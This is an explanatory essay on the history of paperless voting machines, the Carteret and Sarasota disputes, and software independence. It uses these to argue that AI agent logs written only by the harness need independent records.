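# Paper trails for voting machines and verifiable logs for AI systems

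## Paperless voting machines, AI logs and the argument that links them

A paperless voting machine stores votes in memory and prints nothing that the voter can check. Tens of millions of Americans lived in places that used such machines in the 2000s. When a machine lost votes or its totals looked wrong, as in Carteret County, North Carolina, in 2004 and Sarasota County, Florida, in 2006, officials could reprint the same numbers but had no ballots to recount. Most states have since gone back to paper.

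Companies now run AI systems that write code, move files and send email on someone's behalf. People learn what such a system did mostly from a log, which the system's own software usually writes. This resembles the paperless voting machine and suggests a similar remedy. If voters deserved a record that did not depend on the machine, then perhaps the law should require AI developers to keep records that outsiders can check. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of both kinds of system.

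### How a vote becomes a record

The four main voting methods in American polling places differ in when a lasting record of the vote is made and in who or what makes it.

In the most common voting method, the voter marks a paper ballot by hand, filling in an oval beside a name. An optical scanner, either in the polling place or at a central office, reads the marks and adds them to a total, and officials store the paper. The vote is therefore recorded on paper before any computer processes it. If the scanner misreads the marks, the ballot doesn't change, so people can still count the votes by hand.

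A direct-recording electronic machine, or DRE, has no such sheet. The voter chooses on a touchscreen (on some models, with buttons or a dial) and casts the ballot on the machine, whose software then writes the choices to a cartridge or hard drive, as Ballotpedia's *Voting equipment by state* describes. After the polls close, the machine adds up the stored votes. The lasting record is the entry in memory, but the voter sees only the screen. The same software controls the screen and writes the record, so if something goes wrong, a vote shown for one candidate can be stored as a vote for another, or not stored at all. A printout of the totals would not reveal the error, because it comes from the same memory. Simons and Vora (2023), in *Moving to Evidence-Based Elections*, conclude that nobody can know whether the stored selections match what voters chose. Both are on the board of Verified Voting,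 a nonprofit that tracks voting equipment and promotes audits of paper ballots, but their reasoning on this point does not depend on that affiliation.

Some DREs also have a printer that produces a voter-verifiable paper audit trail (VVPAT), a printed record of the voter's choices that the voter can read before casting the ballot. The machine takes its totals from the electronic record, and officials keep the paper in case of an audit or recount. Software still controls the printer, so the paper can be wrong too, but the voter can see the error in time to object.

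A ballot-marking device looks much like a DRE to the voter, who again makes choices on a touchscreen. The device keeps no lasting record of those choices. It prints a completed paper ballot, which serves as the record and is counted by a scanner. Many of these devices print the choices both as text and as a QR code. The scanner reads the code, which voters can't read, so Simons and Vora want audits to use the text. They also cite studies in which most voters did not check their printouts, and they call a computer-printed ballot voter-verifiable, but not voter-verified unless the voter checks it.

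Strictly speaking, a recount is a count of the original ballots that does not rely on the first count. Hand-marked ballots, voter-verified paper audit trails (VVPATs) and ballot-marking devices all provide paper records that can be recounted. A paperless direct-recording electronic (DRE) machine can only report its original count again. Computer scientists call the property it lacks software independence.

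### From punch cards to touchscreens and back

DREs spread because of a dispute over paper. In the 2000 presidential election, the official tally had George W. Bush winning Florida by 537 votes out of about six million. Florida's punch cards were unreliable. When a voter did not fully punch out a bit of card, leaving a "hanging chad", officials argued over what the voter had meant. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Bush v. Gore*, the original tally stood without a completed recount. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which gave states almost $4 billion to replace old equipment. The act also called for a paper record, but its wording allowed paperless machines to qualify. States rushed to buy DREs. Park, in *The Right to Vote Securely*, attributes the choice partly to a poor understanding of the security of electronic voting and partly to fair complaints about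 the older equipment. Simons and Vora think the country misread Florida, because the problem was the punch-card machines and not the use of paper. By 2006, they report, more than three in ten US voters were using paperless DREs, and another 7.5 percent were using mechanical lever machines that also left no paper record. In six states (Delaware, Georgia, Louisiana, Maryland, New York and South Carolina), voters could use only paperless machines.

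The return to paper took much longer. Through the 2000s, independent research groups documented serious security flaws in the machines, and Park recounts that manufacturers dismissed some of the reports or threatened the researchers with legal action. Replacements were expensive, and officials who had just bought DREs had reasons not to call the purchase a mistake. Some jurisdictions added printers to their DREs, while others bought scanners or ballot-marking devices. Georgia used paperless machines from 2002 to 2019, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and now has ballot-marking devices for everyone who votes at a polling place.

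Most of the change nationally came late. In 2016, 22.4 percent of registered voters lived in jurisdictions that used paperless DREs, according to the Brennan Center and Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024*, which projected about 1.4 percent for the 2024 election. The share was 9 percent in 2020, according to Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term 'Paper Ballots'*, which draws on Verified Voting's data. Federal security grants from 2018 onward paid for much of the change, and state laws also helped. Indiana, Mississippi and Tennessee set a deadline of 2024 for a paper record, and Texas gave its counties until 2026.

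### Paperless machines in 2026

In February, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) forecast that about 96 percent of voters would likely have a voter-verifiable paper trail in 2026, 69 percent on hand-marked ballots and 27 percent on ballot-marking devices. It labels the remaining 4 percent as paperless DREs, which is probably too many. Declare News also gives 96 percent, but as the share of registered voters who use paper *ballots*, and it puts DREs without a paper trail at only 1.3 percent in 2024. The most likely reason for the gap is that some DREs have a VVPAT, which prints a record but not a ballot. If so, the share of voters with some paper record of their choices is closer to 99 percent than to 96.

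Counting jurisdictions instead of voters gives a similar result. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025) surveyed election officials and found that over 98 percent of jurisdictions used equipment with a paper ballot or an auditable paper record in the 2024 general election. Only 80 jurisdictions, in three states, reported using any machines without either.

Louisiana is the only state where polling places everywhere still use paperless DREs, even after the November 2026 election. On December 1, WBRZ's *Secretary of State's Office testing new voting systems it is considering adopting* (2026) covered a public test of candidate systems in Baton Rouge. On December 7 the state was still evaluating what to buy, and some of the machines in service were about 35 years old, according to WBRZ's *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines* (2026). Those machines are older than the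 2002 Act and the Florida dispute that led to it.

A 2021 state law requires the next system to produce a paper record of every ballot, so the delay does not come from official attachment to paperless voting. Muller (2026), in *Louisiana courts more voting system vendors ahead of 2028 elections*, attributes the failed purchases to a losing vendor's complaint of unfair bidding in 2018 and to supporters of Donald Trump, who made false claims of fraud and pressed officials until the process stopped in 2021. The Louisiana Secretary of State certified five complete systems and one ballot-marking device in 2025, then reopened certification in June 2026 to admit more vendors. *Procurement Solicitation issued for new voting system network* (KEDM, 2026) reports that an invitation to negotiate for a "new, auditable" statewide system followed in October. Under the plan Muller describes, some parishes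 would get the first new machines in 2027 and the changeover would finish two to three years later, so some Louisianans would vote without paper until 2029 or 2030.

Sources disagree about whether any state besides Louisiana still uses paperless machines. Sherman (2026) reports in *Trump's promise to require only paper ballots stalls* that only Louisiana does. Ballotpedia's September 2025 table of equipment for November 2026 also lists them in Indiana, Mississippi, New Jersey, Tennessee and Texas, in each case alongside paper-based methods.

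### Agents, harnesses and logs

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email on its own. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, through a second piece of software called the *harness*. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and gives the details needed to use it. The harness reads the reply, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which then proposes the next step. A long task may take hundreds of these rounds.

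The harness usually also writes the *AI log*, the stored record of what the system received, produced and did, including its calls to outside tools. Here is an invented entry for an agent that sends an email:

```
run 4471, step 6        12 Nov 2026, 14:03:07
task:          Tell the supplier that delivery has moved to 20 November.
model output:  use tool "send_email"
   recipient:  supplier, orders desk
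   text:       Please note that our delivery date is now 20 November.
tool result:   mail server accepted the message
```

The harness wrote every line of this entry, including the copy of the model's message and the line recording that the mail server accepted it. If a bug made the harness send the email to a second address as well but log only the first, the entry would look the same, and someone with only the log would have nothing to compare it with. An investigator who suspected something could go to the company that runs the mail server, which may keep an *independent record*, meaning a record of the same events written by a party or device that the audited system does not control.

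The arrangement in the example is the usual one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks, the software packages that supply harnesses. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. One AI model read each framework's source code, and a model from another company judged it again. Neither found a framework whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

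They also found logs with pieces missing. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. Its log records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Each of these logs appeared complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness. Because the harness had rejected the missing calls, the logs omitted actions the model had attempted but none that it had carried out.

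### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument from voting machines to AI logs runs as follows.

1. If the only record of what a system did is one that the system itself wrote, nobody can audit the system after a fault.
2. Such faults occur, and they matter.
3. AI logs are now mostly records of this kind.
4. An independent record can be had at a bearable cost.

Therefore the law should require AI developers to keep independent records of model outputs and agent actions.

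The voting debate bears most directly on premise 1, which extends the critics' case against the paperless DRE beyond voting. The premise has a stronger and a weaker reading, and DREs can help to distinguish them. The stronger reading is that investigators with only the system's own record can learn nothing useful. On the weaker reading, they may learn a good deal, including that something went wrong, and still be unable to establish the correct result.

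On premise 2, the debate offers evidence about voting machines and, at most, a reason to look for the same thing in AI systems. The evidence about voting machines includes both faults in real elections and weaknesses that researchers found by attacking machines. Park reports, for example, that participants at a 2019 security conference compromised every device in the room. When people cited such findings as proof of fraud after the 2020 election, more than fifty security researchers wrote that a technical flaw does not show that anyone used it, let alone that it changed a result. Similarly, evidence that an AI log could omit an action is weaker than evidence that it did.

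Premise 3 is a claim about present-day AI software, so testing it requires audits like the one by Dai and colleagues, and no election can confirm or refute it.

Premise 4 draws on voting only by analogy. The states have shown that a large, decentralized system can add an independent record after it is already in use, and their experience gives some idea of how long that takes and what it costs. But storing and checking what AI agents do involves different costs from buying paper and scanners. The premise also assumes that someone can make the independent record. In a polling place, voters can do this because they know how they meant to vote and can mark the ballot by hand or read the printout before casting it.

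## When the only record is the machine's own

The argument's first premise, that nobody can audit a system whose only record is its own, covers three failures. An event may be missing from the log, such as the agent's email to the supplier. The event may be logged incorrectly, for example with the wrong recipient. Or the entry may be correct, but nobody can show that it is when the supplier disputes it. Someone who knows how many entries there should be can detect a missing one by counting. Detecting an incorrect entry or defending a correct one requires a second source for its contents.

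### Carteret County, 2004

Carteret County, on the North Carolina coast, voted on a paperless touchscreen system called the Patriot, made by the California company UniLect. WRAL, a local broadcaster, reported that twelve booths fed a single storage unit during early voting in October 2004. The county believed the unit could hold more than 10,000 ballots, but its setting capped it at 3,005. *Electronic voting still has support* (Pippin, 2004) gives the company's explanation that somebody should have raised the limit to 10,428 three years earlier by changing a setting on the county's election computer. Nobody did, and UniLect's chief software engineer, who thought the change had been made, gave the county's technician the higher figure. Burke County, which used the same system with the right setting, lost no votes.

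Voter number 3,006 cast a ballot at 11:10 a.m. on October 22, according to The Daily Tar Heel (2004). The voting machine accepted that ballot and all the early ballots that followed, but it didn't store any of them.

*New statewide election possible* (Bonner, 2004) describes how state and county officials tried to reproduce the fault two weeks after the election. They cast test votes on a dozen touchscreens until the warning "Voter log full" appeared at ballot 3,016, eleven more than the machine had stored in October. The warning then went on and off while a technician worked the controls to let more votes in. If the machine had behaved the same way during early voting, the warning could have appeared hundreds or thousands of times. Half a dozen precinct workers signed statements that they had not seen it. County staff said it was hard to see, and the instruction manual listed it among other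 messages without explaining what to do about it.

The county's own list of early voters exposed the loss. It had 7,537 names, but only 3,005 ballots were stored. The state elections board first announced the difference, 4,532, as the loss; officials later put it at 4,438. Election offices can make this comparison routinely. GAO (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes one version for a different DRE. That machine keeps a running count of all the ballots ever cast on it, like a car's odometer. If a precinct's register shows that 100 people voted, the counts on its machines should have risen by 100 in total, and the printed results should account for 100 votes.

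In Carteret, officials could even see from the list whose votes were missing. They could not see how those people had voted, because a list showing each voter's choices would end the secret ballot. AI logs allow a similar check wherever another party keeps a count. For example, a mail server's count of the messages it received from an agent could reveal that the agent's log was missing one, even if the server had kept none of the text.

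The missing votes mattered in the race for state agriculture commissioner, where Steve Troxler, a Republican, led the Democratic incumbent, Britt Cobb, by 2,287 votes out of more than three million. On November 30 the state board voted 4–1 to hold a new vote in Carteret alone, open to the people whose ballots the machine had lost and to anyone who had not voted on election day (Robertson, 2004, *N.C. board votes to hold new ag commissioner race in one county*). A judge rejected that plan. The board then ordered a new statewide election, and a judge overturned that too.

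Part of the trouble was legal. The Joint Select Committee on Electronic Voting Systems' *Interim Report to the 2005 General Assembly of North Carolina* (2005) explains that most board members read state law as treating even a limited revote as a "new election", which had to cover the entire original jurisdiction. Calling a new election required four of the board's five votes, which it could not get. According to The Daily Tar Heel (2005), however, the board had decided that three votes were enough.

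Troxler's campaign meanwhile looked for the voters whose votes had been lost and asked them to swear that they had voted for him. If all 4,438 had voted in this race and T of them had chosen Troxler, his final lead would have been 2,287 + T − (4,438 − T), or 2T − 2,151, so he needed 1,076 of their votes to win. By early February the campaign had 1,412 affidavits. *Concession ends doubt in agriculture post race* (Bonner, 2005) reports that Cobb conceded before Troxler could introduce them in evidence, saying that their use would set a precedent for future races. Cobb had already condemned the collection of affidavits as a violation of voters' privacy.

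The affidavits were a poor substitute for the missing ballots, because a candidate's own campaign had gathered them months after the vote and each had a voter's name on it. Taken at face value, they showed that Troxler had won, though not by how much.

Investigators in Carteret learned the cause and size of the loss and the names of the people affected, partly from a list that the machine had not produced. This counts against the stronger reading of premise 1, that investigators can learn nothing useful. The case fits the weaker reading, since nobody could recover the votes. Officials could have counted them from a paper record of each ballot, and the legislature's committee recommended such a record for every voting system in the state.

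### Sarasota County, 2006

The machines in Sarasota County, Florida, did not run out of room. On November 7, 2006, voters there helped to choose a member of Congress for Florida's 13th district, and the official count put the Republican, Vern Buchanan, 369 votes ahead of the Democrat, Christine Jennings. But 18,412 of the county's ballots showed no choice in that race. Election officials call such a blank an undervote. GAO gives the figures for each county in the district:

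| County | Ballots cast | Undervotes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte (part) | 8,962 | 225 | 2.5% |
| DeSoto | 6,672 | 142 | 2.1% |
| Hardee | 4,584 | 269 | 5.9% |
| Manatee (part) | 96,828 | 2,274 | 2.3% |
| Sarasota | 142,532 | 18,412 | 12.9% |

State law called for a manual recount, but Sarasota used the iVotronic, a paperless touchscreen DRE made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S), so county officials could only add up the machines' numbers again. Jennings's lawyers Amunson and Hirsch describe the dispute from her side in *The Case of the Disappearing Votes*. They list three explanations offered for the blanks: an ugly campaign put voters off the race, the ballot's layout led voters to miss it, or the machines dropped their votes.

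The first explanation is easy to dismiss. Voters in the other counties saw the same campaign and did not skip the race in unusual numbers. Sarasota's absentee voters, who used paper, left the race blank only 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.6 percent on the county's touchscreens in early voting and 13.9 percent on election day.

Some evidence pointed to a machine fault. Voters swore that they had chosen Jennings and then found the race blank on the summary screen. The county took several machines out of service on election day, some because they were slow to respond to touch. In August, ES&S had written to Florida officials that the iVotronic could be slow to respond to touch. It promised a software update before the election, but the update never came. Charles Stewart, a political scientist who testified for Jennings, found that undervotes were most common on machines that county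 staff had prepared on their busiest days.

The evidence for the layout is stronger. Ash and Lamperti describe what voters saw in *Florida's District 13 Election in 2006*. The first screen held only the US Senate race, under a bright blue banner. The second screen began with the House race, which took up two lines and had no banner. Another blue banner and the governor's race, which filled 13 lines, came below it. A voter who looked first at the banner could easily miss the House race above it.

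Laurin Frisina and three co-authors tested this explanation in a study whose abstract appears in *Undervotes in Florida* (2006). They found two other counties, Charlotte and Lee, where a short race shared a screen with the governor's race. In both, the short race was for attorney general, and its undervote rate was extraordinarily high. In the part of Charlotte that belonged to the 13th district, the rate ran from 17 to 22 percent, according to Ash and Lamperti, compared with 2.5 percent for Congress. A machine fault would have had to affect whichever short race shared a screen with the governor's race. Michael Herron, one of the co-authors, testified for ES&S, but the comparison is based on election returns and doesn't depend on his word.

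Layout probably explains most of the blanks, but it may not explain all of them. Every Sarasota voter saw the same layout, yet in early voting the machines recorded no House vote for 18.5 percent of people who had chosen Democrats in all five statewide races, compared with 10.2 percent of those who had chosen no Democrats in those races. Ash and Lamperti suggest that the slow screens may have added to the problem, because a voter who touched a name again to make sure could cancel the choice.

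### What testing the machines could show

Jennings asked a Florida court for access to the machines and their source code, the human-readable form of their software. The judge refused, holding that the code was a trade secret of ES&S. A team from Florida State University read the code for the state and agreed unanimously that the software had not caused the undervote, according to passages of its report quoted by The Brad Blog. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker replied that a bug was "still in the running" and called for a closer look at the hardware and software. Jennings had also contested the result in the House of Representatives, whose task force asked GAO for help. GAO ran three tests in late 2007.

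The first test checked the firmware, the program stored inside each machine. GAO selected 115 of the 1,499 machines that had recorded votes, removed their memory chips, and compared the program on each chip with the certified copy that Florida kept. All 115 matched. GAO also watched ES&S rebuild the program from the source code and got an identical result. Together, these results meant that the university team had read the code the machines were running.

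How much can 115 clean machines say about the other 1,384? Suppose that k of N machines carry different firmware. A machine drawn at random is then a good one with probability 1 − k/N. As long as the sample is small compared with N, each later draw has nearly the same chance, so n draws miss every bad machine with a probability of about

(1 − k/N)^n

For N = 1,499, n = 115 and k = 60, this comes to about 0.9 percent, so if 60 machines had been bad, a sample of that size would have had a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. GAO used an exact version of the calculation, sampling separately from machines the county had locked away after the election and machines it had used again. It concluded with 99 percent confidence that no more than 60 machines had different firmware. An earlier state check of six machines was much weaker evidence. By the same formula, it would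 have missed every bad machine about once in 64 tries even if half the machines had been bad.

If at most 60 machines had non-matching firmware, they could not explain the 18,000 blanks, which were spread across nearly all the machines and precincts. But they could explain the margin of 369 votes, since blanking seven Jennings votes on each would have removed 420. And matching firmware shows only that the machines ran the same program, so any bug in the certified program would have been on every machine.

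GAO's second test looked for such a bug. Its staff identified 112 common ways to vote in the House race, such as choosing a candidate, changing the choice on the same screen, or going back to it from the summary. Earlier tests had covered 13 of them. GAO cast a ballot in each of the 112 ways on a machine set up for early voting, and again across nine machines set up for election day. The testers typed a label such as "TB1" as a write-in candidate in another race so they could find each ballot afterwards. The machines recorded all 224 ballots correctly.

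In the third test, GAO deliberately miscalibrated two machines so that the screen registered a touch up to an inch away from the finger. This made the machines harder to use, but on all 39 ballots they stored the choice that the screen displayed.

GAO concluded that it had "increased" but not absolute assurance that the machines had not contributed to the undervote. It said absolute assurance was impossible because nobody could recreate the conditions of the election. Its tests showed how the machines handled ballots whose contents GAO already knew, but the only record of the ballots cast in November 2006 was the one the machines had produced.

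Two computer scientists, David Dill and Dan Wallach, thought GAO had left out important tests. Facing South's *Questions linger following GAO report on contested Fla. congressional race* reports that Wallach complained GAO had not watched ordinary people cast simulated votes or checked the stored machines for signs of miscalibration. Wallach had testified for Jennings, but his point about ordinary voters is a good one, because GAO's testers followed a script and kept touching the screen until it showed the right candidate, and a confused or hurried voter might not do that. At the hearing where GAO presented its results, the task force voted unanimously to dismiss Jennings's challenge.

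### What a paper trail would have settled

With a VVPAT, officials could have compared the printed choices with the stored ones. Thousands of votes for Congress that appeared on paper but not in memory would have shown that the machines were at fault. The same blanks on paper would have shown that the machines had stored what they showed the voter. GAO noted that such a trail could have independently confirmed that the machines recorded votes correctly. A few hours of counting would have settled the question, which was only partly answered after more than a year of litigation and testing.

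A paper trail would not have revealed what the voters meant. Ash and Lamperti warn that a paper recount might only have confirmed 18,000 blanks. A printout would have given voters another chance to notice the omission, but the summary screen had already displayed "No selection made" in red beside any race they had skipped. Most of the people who left the race blank presumably pressed the VOTE button while those words were on the screen. A complete record of an AI agent's work would have the same limit, since it can show what a user typed but not what the user wanted.

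The best evidence of voters' intent in Sarasota was statistical. Ash and Lamperti took the 12,042 touchscreen ballots with a vote in all five statewide races but none for the House, and assumed that these voters had meant to choose someone. They grouped the ballots by how many Democrats each voter had picked elsewhere and by whether the vote was early, then split each group's blank ballots between the House candidates in the same proportions as its recorded votes. This gave Jennings a net gain of 3,279 votes, almost nine times Buchanan's margin. Herron, testifying for ES&S, agreed that she would have won if the undervote had been normal, though the two sides' experts disagreed about why the votes were missing. But no court had overturned a count on the basis of a statistical estimate, and Buchanan kept the seat.

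Sarasota is most likely an example of the third failure. The machines probably recorded accurately what voters had entered, but neither the county nor ES&S could prove it.

### The defence of paperless machines

Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defended paperless machines. He argued that paper was the weaker record because people have to handle it and can lose or swap it, whereas an electronic system has a second memory if the first one fails. Princeton CITP's *Shamos on paper trails* (2008) quotes these arguments and replies that a paper trail supplements the electronic record, so the memory remains if the paper is lost. Defenders also pointed out that many people had gone to jail for tampering with paper ballots, while nobody had demonstrated tampering with a DRE in a real election. The Congressional Research Service's *The Direct Recording Electronic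 Voting Machine Controversy* (2007) called paper trails for DREs largely unproven and questioned whether they would meet legal requirements for voters with disabilities.

The iVotronic kept three copies of every ballot, which protects against a broken memory chip. But one program wrote all three, so an error in the program would have produced three identical wrong copies. In Carteret, a second copy of the stored record would have held the same 3,005 ballots.

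A better safeguard is parallel testing. On election day, officials take randomly chosen machines out of use, cast scripted votes on them as real voters would, and compare the results with the script. This can catch software that works correctly in the laboratory but not in an election. Because officials test only a sample of machines, the formula above limits what a clean result can prove. The test also finds only faults that the script triggers. The Carteret machine would have passed a test of a few hundred ballots because it worked perfectly until ballot 3,006.

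The remaining safeguard was certification, the official approval a machine needed before a state could use it. Its weakness became clear after the source code of a certified Diebold touchscreen machine turned up on the internet in 2003 and outsiders examined it. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) showed that a voter could program a counterfeit of the smartcard that unlocked the machine for each voter, then cast as many ballots as they liked without leaving a trace. When the machine sent its results to the central office, neither end checked the other's identity or whether anyone had altered the data on the way. Maryland and Ohio then hired their own analysts, who confirmed many of the flaws in newer versions, and one team carried out some of the attacks in a mock election.

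California ordered a wider review in 2007. Its Diebold team concluded that the software's controls "do not provide sufficient security to guarantee a trustworthy election". Rubin (2007), an author of the 2004 paper, quotes that sentence in *California source code study results* but had no part in writing it. In December, reviewers for the Ohio Secretary of State's *Project EVEREST* (2007) reported critical weaknesses in nearly every component of the ES&S system, including ways to forge a precinct's results and erase its audit records.

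None of these studies showed that anyone had altered a real election, and none explains what happened in Carteret or Sarasota. But they found flaws in systems that had passed certification, which removed most of the reassurance certification had offered. They also weakened the argument that the machines were secure because no tampering had been proven. If an attacker can change votes and erase the records that would reveal it, we would expect a clean history whether or not anyone had tampered.

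## Independence: a record the machine does not write

The iVotronic's three copies of each ballot could not settle the dispute in Sarasota, for a reason that Roy Saltman had given in 1988, when fewer than 3 percent of registered voters used DREs. "The machine cannot be used to independently verify its own correctness," he wrote for the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Saltman distinguished between recording each voter's choices and adding them up. If the machine keeps each voter's set of choices, officials can check the addition by totalling the sets on another computer. They can't check the recording that way, because the sets come from the same machine that may have misrecorded the choices.

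Even a printout given to the voter would not prove what the machine stored in memory. Saltman later made the general point in OpEdNews (2006) by comparing the voting computer to a delivery vehicle. The vehicle's safe arrival does not show that it is carrying the right goods, so somebody has to inspect them.

### Software independence, word by word

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, who worked at NIST, named the missing property in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006). They wrote the draft for the committee that was preparing new federal guidelines for voting equipment. Under their definition, software independence means that no "undetected change or error" in a voting system's software can lead to an "undetectable change or error" in the outcome of an election. Rivest (2008) explained the wording in more detail in a paper of the same title.

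"Change or error" covers both tampering and ordinary bugs. Rivest asks readers to imagine an adversary who can secretly replace any of the voting software. If the adversary could change the outcome without fear of detection, the system is software dependent. The adversary need not exist, because the thought experiment also covers a programmer's mistake that testing missed.

A fault in the software is "undetected" if nobody has noticed it, but an error in the outcome is "undetectable" only if nobody could discover it from the evidence the system leaves behind. Rivest does not count the software itself as evidence, because a program of that size is too hard to search for every possible bug. The university team's reading of the iVotronic's code and GAO's firmware comparison therefore could not have made that machine software independent, however careful they were.

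The word "outcome" narrows the definition. Rivest excludes software that might sway voters by showing one candidate's name slightly brighter than another's, because there is no correct outcome until voters have indicated their choices. By the same reasoning, a confusing layout like Sarasota's falls outside the definition.

Rivest and Wack also distinguish a weak form of the property from a strong one. In a weakly software-independent system, people can detect a wrong outcome but cannot correct it. In a strongly independent system, officials can also recover the right outcome without rerunning the election. Which form a system has may depend on the law. A DRE with a printer is strongly independent if the state accepts VVPAT printouts as official ballots, but weakly independent if the state allows the paper only as evidence that something went wrong.

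Carteret County discovered that votes were missing but could not recover them. Its machines did not meet even the weak definition, because if the software had switched votes between candidates instead of losing them, the number of ballots would have matched the list of early voters, and comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

Parallel testing can show that the software misbehaves, but not whether the misbehaviour changed the result. If officials fear that it did, they can only hold the election again. Rivest adds that an accomplice among the real voters could signal to malicious code that it was not in a test.

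### What the definition left out

Version 2.0 of the federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines adopted the principle in 2021 and extended it to hardware faults. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) formalized the definition mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence* and found that it had left several points unspecified.

Whether an error is "undetectable" depends on the checks available, so a system is software independent only with respect to a particular set of audits. Those audits must be legal and affordable. If only a very expensive forensic examination could reveal an error, and nobody will pay for one, the error is undetectable in practice. A new audit technique can make an old system software independent, much as DNA testing let investigators learn more from evidence they already had.

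So a system may be software independent because someone *could* count its paper by hand, but whether a particular election was well checked depends on what officials did with the paper. Rivest would call an optical-scan system software independent even in a state that skipped the audit after a lopsided result, though he thought officials should always do some audit.

Jamroga and colleagues illustrate the gap with a deliberately weak audit. Voters mark paper ballots, and a scanner makes an image of each one. Auditors tally all the images again but compare only one, chosen at random, with its paper ballot. Because that comparison could expose altered images, the system satisfies the 2006 definition. But if the software had altered 2 percent of the images, the audit would have only a 2 percent chance of detecting the change.

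The original definition also set no penalty for false alarms. A system that rejected every result, right or wrong, would satisfy it, since no wrong result would ever get through. Jamroga and colleagues therefore measure an audit by two numbers. The first, ε, is the greatest chance that it rejects a correct outcome. The second, δ, is the greatest chance that it accepts a wrong one, whatever the attacker does to the software. An official who ignored the evidence and rejected results at random with probability p would have ε = p and δ = 1 − p, which add up to 1. Even the loosest version of software independence requires an audit that does better than this:

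ε + δ < 1

A full hand count of hand-marked ballots has ε = 0 and δ = 0, provided officials have kept the ballots safe and admitted only eligible voters. A risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample of the same ballots, has ε = 0 and a δ that officials choose in advance, such as 5 percent.

### Five ways of voting

The methods in use or on offer fare very differently under the definition.

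| Method | What could reveal a software fault | Could officials recover the right outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Paperless DRE | No record of the votes except the machine's | No |
| DRE with a VVPAT | Voters reading the paper, then a hand count | Yes, if voters checked the paper and the law accepts it |
| Hand-marked ballot | A hand count | Yes, if officials kept the ballots safe |
| Ballot-marking device | Voters reading the printout, then a hand count | Yes, if voters caught any printing errors |
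| End-to-end cryptographic voting | Voters' receipts and public mathematical checks | Yes, in most proposed systems |

Hand-marked ballots are the simplest case, because software reads the vote only after the voter has finished writing it. The method can also be very accurate. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) cites Minnesota's 2008 US Senate race, in which scanners and a hand recount of 2.4 million votes agreed to within 0.01 percent. Other software can still matter. Rivest gives the example of an electronic poll book, the list of people who have voted. If it leaves no paper record of its own, officials who compare the number of ballots with the number of names must trust its software.

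With a VVPAT or a ballot-marking device, software produces the paper too. Rivest still classes both as software independent, assuming that enough voters will read what the machine prints. Jamroga and colleagues group ballot-marking devices with paperless DREs, as machines whose code voters have to trust blindly. Stark, the statistician who invented the risk-limiting audit, worked on both this paper and the one with Appel, so the two are not separate criticisms of the devices. The dispute is mostly about how voters behave, and there is some evidence on that.

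Paper is a weak check on a voting machine that can still print on it after the voter has last looked at it. Some ballot-marking devices print and scan along a single paper path, and Appel and Stark point out that altered software could add a vote to the ballot at that stage. They make the same objection to VVPAT printers.

### Verification without a paper ballot

End-to-end verifiable voting replaces the paper record of each vote with cryptography. *Stop the Presses* (Castro, 2007), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, describes one such system, VoteHere. The voter makes choices on a DRE, which encrypts the ballot and issues a receipt. The receipt lets the voter find the encrypted ballot later but does not reveal the vote, so it is no use to a vote buyer. After the polls close, officials publish all the encrypted ballots online, where voters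 can check that theirs are included. Officials then pass the ballots through a mixnet, which shuffles them to break the link with the voters and lets outsiders check that no ballot was added or changed. Finally, officials decrypt and count the shuffled ballots.

None of this would help if the machine had encrypted the wrong choice at the start. Many designs therefore let the voter challenge the machine. The machine must commit to an encrypted ballot before the voter reveals whether they will challenge it. If they do, it must reveal what it encrypted, and the voter discards that ballot and starts again. Rivest and Wack say that in many such schemes a voter can catch a false ballot with a probability of at least one half. If a machine falsified 20 ballots and all 20 voters checked, it would escape notice with a probability of at most (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. If each voter had only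 a one-in-ten chance of checking, that limit would rise to 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. For 200 false ballots at the same rate of checking, it would fall to about one in 28,000.

End-to-end verifiability requires more than software independence. Jamroga and colleagues show this with a hypothetical election in which one trusted official privately counts the paper ballots and compares the result with the computer's. Faulty software could not change the outcome unnoticed, so the system is software independent. But the official could announce a false result, and no voter would be able to tell. An end-to-end system must also guard against dishonest officials, so it lets each voter check a ballot and lets anyone check the count. Similarly, if an AI developer's own staff compared the harness's log with a second log and published only their conclusion, they could report a false result without outsiders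 being able to tell.

The method has been slow to reach public elections. Rubin told a U.S. House hearing in July 2004 that everyone would be voting on cryptographic systems 20 years later. In 2023 Jamroga and colleagues reported pilots but no wide use in political elections. Appel and Stark consider the paperless versions too immature for public elections and warn that a voter's phone or computer could encrypt a different vote from the one the voter chose.

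### A log of every screen and touch

In *Replayable Voting Machine Audit Logs* (2008), Cordero and Wagner tried to get more information from the DRE's own records. Wagner had been on the team that reviewed the iVotronic's code for Florida. Some Sarasota voters said that the House race had never appeared on their screens, or that their choice was missing from the summary. The team could test these claims only indirectly, because the machines had kept no record of what voters saw.

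Cordero and Wagner's logger stores an image of the whole screen each time the display changes, and records where the voter touches the screen and which keys they press. An investigator can replay a session step by step, with a cross-hair marking each touch. To protect the secret ballot, the log contains no times and stores the sessions in random order. Otherwise, someone who had noticed when a neighbour voted might be able to pick out the neighbour's session.

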